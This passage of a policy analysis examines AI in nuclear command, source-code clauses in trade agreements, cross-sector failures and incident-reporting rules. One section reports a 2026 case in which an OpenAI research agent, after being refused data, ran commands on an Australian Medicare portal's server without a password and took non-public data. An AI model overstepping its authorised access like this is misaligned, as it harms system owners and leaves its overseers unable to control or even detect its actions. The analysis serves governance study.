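Critics answer that most of the danger arises before the launch decision. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments find the launch algorithm relatively easy to disavow, though none has formally renounced it. The General Assembly's concerns included fabricated outputs, people's tendency to trust automated advice, and less time to respond. On 4 December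 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons issued a call for human control that explicitly named early-warning systems, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

The table shows how far each commitment reaches, on an ordinary reading of its words.

| Stage | What AI might do | US–China, 2024 | France and Britain | Resolution 80/23 |
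|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether a signal is a missile | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Decision | Choose to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | Send the order to submarines | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the first two rows matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could make this judgement because he saw separate pieces of evidence that conflicted. If software had combined them into a single estimate, such as a 97% chance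 of attack, he would have had much less evidence to question.

If a warning system raised one false alarm every ten years and a real attack happened once in a thousand years, it would raise 100 false alarms for every true one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, there would still be ten for every true one, or about 91%. But officers would by then have worked with the system for decades without seeing it fail, and would be more inclined to believe it. A president who approved a launch on its advice would still have complied with the 2024 pledge.

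The critics have the stronger case, because the narrow pledge bans something that no government openly wants to do and does little about mistakes people make because they trust a machine. Better warning software could still make the world safer by preventing some false alarms, and resolution 80/23 does not forbid it. A more useful pledge would require at least one source of warning that does not pass through that software, and enough time for someone to compare the warnings.

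### Who should write the rules

Some governments and experts think only the nuclear powers should handle this subject, because only they know how their systems work and can change them. Two governments can also agree on a sentence quickly, as Biden and Xi did, whereas a single objection can block it at a conference of 191 parties. An American government that fears centralised control of AI would be unlikely to accept a role for a global AI agency.

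Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war, so they can fairly ask how the nuclear powers intend to avoid an accidental one. The nuclear powers also have no forum of their own for discussing this. The NPT recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and the 2024 statement covers two. Their preference for small groups resembles forum shopping, since it keeps the subject away from bodies where other states could outvote them.

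Wider talks have started but are poorly suited to command systems. In June 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first UN exchange devoted to military AI (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment, after Russian opposition (Arab News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Even strong rules on autonomous weapons might not cover a program that only advises a president, because it doesn't select targets or fire weapons.

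The most realistic course seems to be for the nuclear powers to agree on the rules and then report on them to the NPT parties or the General Assembly, much as resolution 80/23 requests. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, but thinks AI may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear subjects.

### What verification would require

Lonergan noted that the new American and Chinese channels have no verification or enforcement, and classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. A rule on AI would be much harder to verify than New START, under which inspectors could count missiles in silos. A program can be copied in seconds, and a computer that only gives advice looks the same as one that can send orders.

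To check the narrow pledge, inspectors would have to confirm that no launch order can go out until a person acts. The best evidence would be physical, such as a key or switch between the computers and the launch equipment, because it would remain valid when the software changed. Inspectors would also need some assurance that the military had not built a hidden route around the switch, which they could not get by inspecting the declared route.

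A pledge that covered warning and advice would require far more access. Inspectors would need to know which software was running, what officers saw on their screens, how long they had to respond and how often they overruled the system. Governments could exchange a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The fingerprint would not reveal how the software worked, but someone would still have to compare it with the software on the machine in use. Much of the other information would help an enemy deceive or disable the system, so governments would probably refuse to share it. The broader pledge addresses the more likely danger but is harder to verify.

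Some weaker measures would still be useful. Perry World House pointed out that, because much AI comes from private companies, its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. Militaries could also run exercises with planned false alarms from the warning software, and publish how often officers caught them. Unverified promises have partly worked before. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced, without a treaty or inspections, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries made large withdrawals, although outsiders have never been able to confirm how fully Russia kept its promise.

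## Trade agreements that protect source code

Trade law, like military secrecy, can make it harder to check AI software. Many trade agreements forbid a government to demand a company's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a condition of selling in that country. But safety regulators want to examine software, training data and test records before they approve products that rely on AI. The EU's AI Act lets its enforcement authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to check compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient. These trade and safety rules come closer to a strict treaty conflict than most of the overlaps in aviation, shipping or nuclear power.

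### The clauses compared

After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the remaining members kept the agreement's source-code clause in its successor, the CPTPP. Article 14.17 bars a member from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company of another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software or products containing it. According to Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020), the official Canadian explanation, the ban covers only mass-market software and does not apply to software in critical infrastructure. The chapter does not define "mass-market software" or "critical infrastructure".

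The Software Freedom Law Center, which advises free-software developers, argued in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) that such exclusions leave little of the rule in effect. It treated a paragraph on complying with domestic law as one of these exclusions, but that paragraph only lets a government require changes to the code and gives it no right to read the code.

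The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020 has a broader ban. Article 19.16, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, is not limited to mass-market software and does not exclude critical infrastructure. It also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". A regulator or court may still require a company to hand over its code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

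Article 8.73 of the 2019 EU–Japan agreement bars either side from requiring access to source code, whether or not as a condition of sale. It has exceptions for competition law, intellectual property and government purchasing, but not for safety inspections.

Negotiators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) also considered a clause protecting source code for an agreement on electronic commerce. They dropped it after the Biden administration withdrew earlier American proposals in 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Digital Watch's *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations* attributes the withdrawal to a wish to preserve room for domestic policy. On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members with about 70% of world trade adopted arrangements to bring the agreement into force, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Sixty-six WTO members adopt WTO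 Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). They are aiming for mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). The United States has not joined them.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–Japan | WTO e-commerce text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Source code | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code | Neither |
| Bans | Demands made as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Any demand | Nothing |
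| Leaves out | Software that is not mass-market; critical infrastructure | Neither | Neither | Does not arise |
| Exception for safety regulators | None specific | Specific investigations, inspections and examinations | None specific | Does not arise |

The three agreements with a source code clause also have general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and separate exceptions for national security.

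### Weights, training records and code

Suppose a Canadian airline wants a machine-learning landing aid that finds the runway in camera images, and an American company and a Japanese company each offer one. Canada's aviation regulator, Transport Canada, asks for the source code, the model's weights, its training records and its test results before approving either design. Weights are the numbers, often millions of them, set during training that determine how the model responds to an image. The USMCA protects the American company, and the CPTPP protects the Japanese one.

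None of the agreements defines source code. In ordinary use, the term means instructions that people write in a programming language. A trained model's weights are not written this way, so they probably fall outside all three clauses. The AI Act also treats access to source code separately from access to a trained model's "parameters".

The American company could argue instead that its weights are part of an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as "a defined sequence of steps" that solves a problem. A trained network does perform a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. But Article 19.16 protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it, and developers normally store weights in a separate file. A panel could still read the article to cover weights, although the wording is against this. It could reason that weights are now the most valuable part of many products, much as arbitrators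 read an 1839 treaty to cover a modernised railway. Training records and test results are even harder to describe as code.

The clauses therefore protect source code, the part of a machine-learning system that regulators usually need least. An image network with 25 million weights may take only a few hundred lines of code to define, many of them from public libraries. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that code alone often reveals little about an AI system, and that people can assess the system only when it is in use.

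Source code still matters for some questions. If the company accidentally put the same airports in its training and test images, checking the code that separated the two sets may be the quickest way to find the mistake. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) expects authorities to require source code after an accident, even though the code rarely explains much about a machine-learning system. The USMCA allows this under its exception for specific investigations, which plainly covers accident inquiries.

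### Approving the landing aid

Transport Canada has a fairly easy case under the CPTPP for requesting the Japanese company's source code, because a landing aid for airliners is not mass-market software. The case would be less clear if the company had built its product on a general-purpose AI model that anyone can buy, because the clause also covers products containing mass-market software. Canada could then argue that air transport is critical infrastructure. A nuclear regulator could make the same argument about software that monitors a reactor, and it would be unlikely to be disputed.

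Neither argument works against the American company, so Canada would have to show that a routine approval is a "specific" inspection or examination. The United States could object that approval is a condition of sale, which is what the article forbids. If every approval counted as a specific examination, the exception might seem to cancel the rule.

Canada has the better argument, because it would be examining one design from one applicant, and neither "inspection" nor "examination" implies that anyone suspects wrongdoing. This reading would still leave the ban covering most software, which needs no regulator's approval before sale. Regulators can already examine the source code of conventional flight software during certification, and neither government appears to have treated this as a breach. However, no panel has ruled on the point. Transport Canada would be safest if it asked for code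 only when something in a particular application gave it a reason, and recorded that reason. A standing rule that every applicant must file its code would be easier to attack.

The USMCA exception also covers only disclosure to a regulator. Governments often leave ship inspections to private classification societies, which could perhaps act as the regulator's agents. But Canada could not use the exception to make an American company open its code to an independent auditor chosen by the company, even though the MASS Code calls for the software on autonomous ships to be auditable.

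If Air France ordered the Japanese landing aid, EASA would have the hardest task justifying a demand for the source code, because the EU–Japan agreement has no exception for inspections. EASA would have to show that it needed the code to protect human life. Japan could propose a less intrusive check, such as running EASA's images through the system at the company's offices. If that answered EASA's questions, the demand would probably fail, but it should succeed if the system had mistaken a taxiway for a runway and EASA could find out why only by reading the code.

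The AI Act's conditions for requesting source code fit this test well. If an authority asked for a Japanese supplier's code for a reactor's safety system only after tests and documents had failed to show whether the system complied, it would have strong evidence that it needed the code.

None of the clauses requires a regulator to approve a product whose maker has not shown it to be safe. Transport Canada could set a demanding safety standard, let each company choose what evidence to offer, and refuse approval if the evidence fell short. A company might then volunteer its source code. But if no applicant could win approval without doing so, the other government could reasonably call this a disguised requirement to disclose code.

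No AI treaty in force requires a state to obtain source code, so a state can comply with its trade agreements by not requesting it. This is a conflict only in Pauwelyn's wider sense, in which one rule permits what another forbids. A binding MASS Code could change this if it required source code audits. A flag State in the CPTPP could comply with that requirement for specialised navigation software, but one with obligations to Japan under the EU–Japan agreement would have to rely on the exception for protecting life.

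### Audits and forced technology transfer

Critics think the clauses already deter regulators from asking for source code. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, objected that the USMCA exception allows redress only after harm has occurred, and that a regulator may need the code to establish grounds for an investigation. It also warned that blocking scrutiny before deployment makes AI more of a "black box". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, similarly argued in *CUSMA 2026* that Article 19.16 of the agreement could impede AI regulation.

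In its first objection, Public Citizen gives too little weight to the words "inspection" and "examination", neither of which requires earlier harm. The objection is stronger for software that needs no approval, such as a maintenance program an airline buys to save money, because the regulator has no obvious occasion to examine it and may have to wait until something goes wrong. The criticism about independent audits is also sound, particularly for countries whose regulators lack expertise in AI.

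Supporters see the clauses as protection against governments that use safety as a pretext to obtain foreign technology. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the ban among the chapter's most important commitments because it protects intellectual property. The fear has some basis, since China's banking regulator issued rules in late 2014 that would have required technology suppliers to hand over source code. It suspended the rules the following spring after foreign protests. Disclosure can also harm competition, because losing a trade secret may hurt a small company more than a large one.

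The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the USMCA's digital rules have proved durable and "sufficiently flexible", and that the adoption of similar rules in later agreements is a sign of growing consensus (CCIA (2025)). The WTO talks suggest otherwise, since the source code clause failed in the widest negotiation that considered it. In *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*, National Board of Trade Sweden regretted the omission, so even governments that joined the talks disagree.

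For aircraft and reactors, I would expect the exceptions to suffice in most disputes.

The more likely harm is that a cautious regulator, advised by trade lawyers, asks for less than it needs. Clearer treaty drafting would remove much of that risk. For example, the EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, keeps the ban but preserves the right of regulators and product-testing bodies to see source code before or after sale to check that the software complies with the law.

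### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The three North American governments could have made a similar change when they reviewed the USMCA in July 2026, but the United States declined to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The refusal starts a series of annual reviews (Van Dyk (2026), *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*), and the agreement will expire in 2036 unless the three countries agree to extend it (CBS News (2026), *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*). Until then, Article 19.16 binds Transport Canada.

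Canada and Mexico reaffirmed in November that they wanted to renew the USMCA (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). In early December, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the G20 summit could produce an interim deal, though technical talks might continue afterwards (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

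Little of this has publicly concerned source code. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by an association of trade compliance professionals, found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts. It lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change. Such a letter could settle the main uncertainty by confirming that safety certification counts as a specific examination. But if it classed weights as source code, Transport Canada would have to rely on the exception to request evidence it can now request freely.

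### International standards under WTO law

All WTO members, including Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU, also belong to the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. It covers the rules governments set for products and the procedures they use to check compliance. It does not ban requests for source code. A government may regulate for safety if its rules restrict trade no more than necessary. When it checks a product, it may ask only for the information it needs, and it must protect the maker's commercial interests. Under this agreement, Transport Canada could ask for code, weights and records if it could explain why it needed each one.

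The agreement also requires governments to base their technical rules on a relevant international standard where one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. If a safety rule follows such a standard, WTO panels presume it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The USMCA repeats the duty to use international standards and requires a government to explain any substantial departure from them, according to Canada Gazette (2020).

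WTO rules can give a voluntary standard legal weight. In 2002 the EU lost a WTO case to Peru over a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a European species. The EU had not based its rule on a voluntary international food standard that let other species carry the name with a suitable label. But Peru had to prove that the standard would have achieved the EU's aims, so a regulator that wants stricter rules than an international standard starts with some advantage.

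If ICAO adopted a standard that listed model weights and training records as evidence for assessing a machine-learning system, a regulator that asked for exactly those items would be hard to challenge under the WTO agreement. Without such a standard, each regulator has to justify its own list of required evidence. The MASS Code may already count as an international standard for imported ship equipment, because it is voluntary and IMO is open to all states. But its call for auditable software is too general to show that an inspector needs the source code.

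It is less clear whether the joint machine-learning standard from SAE and EUROCAE counts as international. The WTO agreement recognises a standards body as international only if it is open to at least all WTO members. In 2012 WTO judges refused to recognise a dolphin-protection scheme as such a body because new countries could join only by invitation. A government that disliked the aviation standard could question whether SAE, an American industry body, and EUROCAE, a European one, are open enough.

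A regulator that followed an international standard would still be bound by the bans in the USMCA and the EU–Japan agreement, though following the standard would help it prove that it needed the code. Governments also cannot count on the WTO to settle a dispute, because it has had no working appeals body since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

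## Failures that cross sectors: satellite signals, software and shared AI models

Even a regulator that obtained all the source code it asked for would see only the products its own industry submits. Transport Canada could approve a landing aid without learning that a ship's navigation system and a power plant's monitoring software contain the same faulty component. Engineers look for such common-cause failures within a single aircraft or reactor, but no treaty assigns anyone to look for them across industries.

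Reliability engineers often measure the danger with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that would also disable its backup. In the earlier example of two reactor protection systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a beta factor of 5% would make them fail together about once in 20,000 demands instead of once in a million. Halving each system's failure rate would halve the joint rate, but removing the shared cause would cut it about fifty-fold. Industries back each other up in a similar way. When airports close, emergency planners count on ships and trains, and they count on the electricity supply throughout.

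### Interference with satellite navigation

Aircraft and ships get their positions from the same satellites, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that receivers calculate a false position (spoofing). Six northern European governments counted more than 122,000 affected flights between January and April 2025. Spoofing can also cause problems far from the transmitter, because an aircraft's receiver that has accepted false data may not recover until after landing.

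On 17 March 2025 the heads of ICAO, IMO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, signed a joint statement. According to IMO, they expressed "grave concern" about interference with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. They urged governments to protect the frequencies these systems use and to keep enough older navigation aids working as a backup. Goward, who heads a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, noted in *UN agencies denounce GNSS interference* (2025) that the agencies had issued similar warnings separately but never jointly.

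The ITU's rules are the most directly relevant, since its treaties forbid harmful interference with other countries' radio services. Its Radio Regulations Board urged Israel to stop interference that had affected safety services and to report back. According to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, the Board also noted "with great concern" that other cases had persisted despite the joint statement. The Board can publish summaries of cases and have ITU staff call the governments concerned to meetings, but it cannot fine anyone. Armed forces do much of the jamming, yet under the ITU's constitution governments keep "entire freedom" over military radio installations and need only prevent interference as far as possible.

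ICAO could go further, because Article 54(k) of the Chicago Convention requires its Council to report breaches to the Assembly. The Council wrote to North Korea and gave it thirty days to reply. When the deadline passed on 5 June 2025 without an answer, the Council decided to report the matter, according to the ICAO record of the decision. It reported Russia under the same article. On 3 October the Assembly endorsed both findings, agreeing that interference from North Korea and from Russian territory breached the convention (ICAO, 2025). Article 89 leaves states free to act as they see fit in a war, which gave Russia at least an argument, but the Council still found a breach.

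The Assembly overwhelmingly backed the resolution on Russia, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025), but ICAO has no policing powers. The convention's strongest penalty against a state is to suspend its vote, and the Assembly can do that only after the state has defaulted in a formal dispute under Article 84. IMO has no comparable procedure for declaring a member in breach. Ships suffered the same interference, but IMO could do little more than warn them and sign the statement.

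The three agencies' rules did not conflict. The ITU dealt with the transmissions, ICAO with their effect on flights and IMO with their effect on ships. This division of labour was workable, but enforcement was weak. It helped that interference is easy to recognise, because many crews lose their position in the same area at the same time, and that specialists can often trace the transmitter. Even so, the agencies issued their joint statement only after years of separate warnings. Electricity grids, which use satellite time to synchronise their measurements, have no global body that could have signed the statement.

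### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it crashed, the whole computer crashed too. Many machines then restarted and crashed repeatedly. About 8.5 million computers went down, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

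The company had a program for checking such updates. According to TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*, a flaw in this program let the bad file through, and the root cause was partly a mismatch in the number of input fields. The file relied on 21 inputs and Falcon supplied 20, but the checker was also built for 21. The check was therefore not independent of the file, and many common-cause failures get past inspection this way.

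Airlines suffered most visibly. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike and the global IT outage explained* (2024) reported that more than 46,000 flights ran late that day, and that the failure disrupted communication between aircraft and ground staff and cost Delta Air Lines an estimated $500 million. The failure also hit ports, and Poland's largest container terminal, in Gdańsk, asked companies to stop sending containers. Hospitals cancelled surgery and some American emergency call centres were down for hours, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

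CrowdStrike told its customers, and the US cybersecurity agency published an alert the same day, but no treaty required anyone to tell ICAO or IMO. ICAO's accident rules cover events between the time people board an aircraft to fly and the time they leave it, so thousands of flights that never boarded do not count as accidents. IMO's casualty rules concern the operation of ships, so they do not cover disruption at a container terminal. The US transport department opened an investigation, but it concerned Delta's treatment of its passengers.

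Such an outage would now produce more reports in Europe, because the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires companies in sectors including air transport, shipping, energy and health to send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Governments had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, three months after the outage. Because the reports come from many industries, authorities could see within a day that airlines and hospitals had the same problem. This is the closest Europe has to a cross-sector warning system, but it covers incidents that seriously disrupt a service or cause considerable damage, so software that keeps running but gives slightly wrong answers may never trigger a report.

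Computers in remote operations centres could fail in the same way. If several centres ran the same security program, a faulty update like CrowdStrike's could cut off dozens of crewless ships within the hour. Each ship would enter the fallback state that its flag State had approved for one ship losing its connection, and nobody would have checked what happens in a busy strait when ten ships stop at the same time.

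### One AI model in many products

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. Suppose an aircraft maintenance firm, a shipping company and a nuclear utility all use the same model, the first to summarise inspection records, the second to condense safety warnings for its masters, and the third to search old reports on welds. The supplier updates the model, and the new version sometimes drops the last rows of a long table. A mechanic misses a worn part, a ship passes too close to a wreck, and an engineer overlooks a recorded crack. Each organisation would probably blame a careless employee, although the update also contributed to all three errors.

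Sector bodies are badly placed to find the shared fault because they approve products. EASA deals with the company that makes the aircraft or its equipment, and a nuclear regulator deals with the plant's operator. The model's supplier is usually neither, and it may be in another country and have a contract that keeps the model's details confidential. Many of the tools also need no approval. EASA would require a certified system to use a frozen model, so the supplier could not suddenly change it, but an office program that summarises records may run on whatever version the supplier currently offers. Programmers in all three industries might also use the same model to write ordinary software, and repeat the same mistake in products that contain no AI.

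The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from products. Every supplier must give documentation to companies that build on its model, explaining what the model can and cannot do. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each completed 10¹⁵ operations a second would pass that mark in about 12 days. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

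Under Article 55, the supplier of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The supplier must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine suppliers for breaking them since August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests, and order a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model.

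A fault like the dropped table rows could easily escape these rules. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the code of practice that suppliers can follow concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Those priorities are right for deliberate misuse and runaway systems, but a supplier could test thoroughly for all four and never check whether its model reads maintenance tables correctly. The threshold also measures training effort, which is a poor guide to how many products depend on a model. A small, cheap model used in 10,000 industrial tools could fall below the threshold, while a larger one that hardly anyone has bought is above it.

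The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, built the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, order access to these systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it cooperates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive the serious-incident reports for these systems and take charge of their conformity assessments.

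The AI Office has no such role for systems related to the products in Annex I of the Act, which include drones and marine equipment, or for safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. Sector and national authorities remain responsible for those because they know the products better, a point made in the preamble to the amendments. As a result, the authorities that supervise a model's most dangerous uses do not supervise the model itself, and they know less about it than the AI Office does.

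Under the AI Act, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. An energy regulator that enforced the Act could make such a request. EASA and the maritime authorities could not, because the Act's provisions on market surveillance do not extend to the products in Section B of Annex I. They would have to get the information from the manufacturer or rely on the AI Office to share it voluntarily.

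### The channels for reporting incidents

Whether anyone connects the mechanic, the ship and the weld depends on which events people report, and to whom.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Who tells whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention | An accident or serious incident during a flight | The state where it happens tells the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture, and usually ICAO | With a minimum of delay |
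| IMO's casualty investigation code | Loss of a ship, a death or severe pollution | The investigating state sends its report to IMO | After the inquiry |
| 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | A radioactive release that may cross a border and threaten another state's safety | The state tells the states at risk and the IAEA | Forthwith |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, among others | The system's provider tells a national authority | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
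| AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident involving the model | The model's provider tells the AI Office | Without undue delay |

Governments adopted the nuclear convention five months after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Its duty to notify is the strictest of the five, but it applies only when radioactive material is released. If a shared AI model missed a crack in a weld and an inspector found it before any release, the convention would not require a report. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate, voluntary system through which regulators share lessons from smaller events, but its reports are not public.

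Aviation collects far more information about minor problems. EU law requires pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to report many kinds of safety hazard within 72 hours, and stores the reports in a common European database. An analyst using the database might notice five missed inspections at five maintenance firms. But reports do not have to name the AI model behind a piece of software, and the mechanic may not know which model it is. Shipping collects the least of the three, because IMO's code makes an investigation compulsory only after the most serious casualties. Most near misses at sea are not reported outside the companies involved.

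Each of the five channels carries reports upward within a single regime. ICAO has no duty to pass an accident report to IMO, even if the report lists software that ships also use as a cause. The AI Office must forward incident reports on the systems it supervises to the authority in the country where the provider, or its legal representative in the EU, is based, even if nobody there uses the product. The AI Act's incident rules for high-risk systems do not cover aircraft or ship equipment, so incidents involving that equipment are reported only through the aviation or maritime channels, where nobody has to mention AI.

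### Notice of the Medicare breach

Outside these channels, a government may learn of an incident only if the company chooses to report it. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

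OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of its agents' training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at the United Nations a few days later, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

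About 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and 29 passed afterwards. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. Under the AI Act's 15-day limit for most serious incidents, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under aviation's 72-hour limit, it would have heard by 15 August, still eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the first period, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents in operation. Airlines already monitor flight data to catch unreported problems.

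The AI Act probably would not have required a report even if the portal had been in Germany. Its duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the breach occurred during the training of an internal model, without the safeguards of its public products. A model used only internally may not count as being on the market. International law does little to fill the gap. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, but that duty binds only governments, which cannot pass on information that companies have not given them.

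In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation. It offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. Australian officials were less willing to rely on cooperation. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) judged the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit this kind of incident. The review predicted more such incidents and pointed to comparable cases abroad that OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed.

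The review recommended that the government consider compulsory AI incident reports with fixed deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but this created no reporting duty. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that AI laws planned from 2027 may include one.

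The direct harm was small, and a statistics portal is less critical than a reactor, but the notice would have had the same weaknesses if the target had been a port or an airline. OpenAI had to choose an address, news of national importance went to a junior inbox, and the agency that understood the server was slow to tell the officials who would understand the wider problem. An Australian law would improve this in Australia, but it would not help another country unless that country had a similar law and the company knew whom to call there.

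### What shared reports would catch

A simple illustrative calculation shows roughly how much regulators lose by keeping reports apart. Suppose the faulty model causes an average of one minor event a month in each of aviation, shipping and nuclear power. The events occur at random, and a regulator opens an inquiry if it sees at least three in a month. If a regulator sees an average of *m* events a month, the probability of an inquiry in any given month is 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

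For one regulator, *m* is 1 and the probability of opening an inquiry is about 8%. The probability that at least one of the three regulators opens an inquiry is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. If all three send their reports to one place, *m* is 3 and the probability rises to about 58%. On average, the separate regulators would take about four and a half months to notice the fault, and the pooled system would take less than two.

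Pooling also produces more false alarms. Suppose the model is sound, and unrelated causes produce similar-looking events at an average of 0.2 a month in each sector. The separate regulators would open a needless inquiry in about 0.3% of months, or once in 24 years, and the pooled system in about 2.3%, or once in three and a half years. Part of the pooled system's advantage therefore comes from having a lower threshold relative to the number of reports it receives. Raising that threshold to four events removes this effect.

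| System | Catches the fault in a given month | False alarm in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| Three regulators, each acting at three events | 22% | 0.3% |
| Pooled reports, acting at three events | 58% | 2.3% |
| Pooled reports, acting at four events | 35% | 0.3% |

At the same rate of false alarms, pooling still catches the fault about one and a half times as often. The lower threshold is probably the better choice, since a needless inquiry every few years does little harm compared with leaving a shared fault in aircraft and reactors for several more months. A single severe event, such as a crash, is enough to open an inquiry, so the calculation hardly matters in those cases.

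These figures assume that each report names the AI model involved. Otherwise, an analyst would have to count every event in which some software gave a wrong answer. If those averaged one a month in each sector, the pooled system would open a needless inquiry in 58% of months, and officials would soon stop taking it seriously. The easiest improvement is therefore to add a field for the AI model and its version to each sector's reporting form. ICAO could do this by amending Annex 13, IMO by changing the format for casualty reports, and the IAEA by agreeing it with the regulators that exchange lessons. They could do so whether or not governments agree on a central AI body. Equipment makers would have to find out from their suppliers which model they were using, and some of them probably don't know.

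## One central AI body or many: the argument over fragmentation

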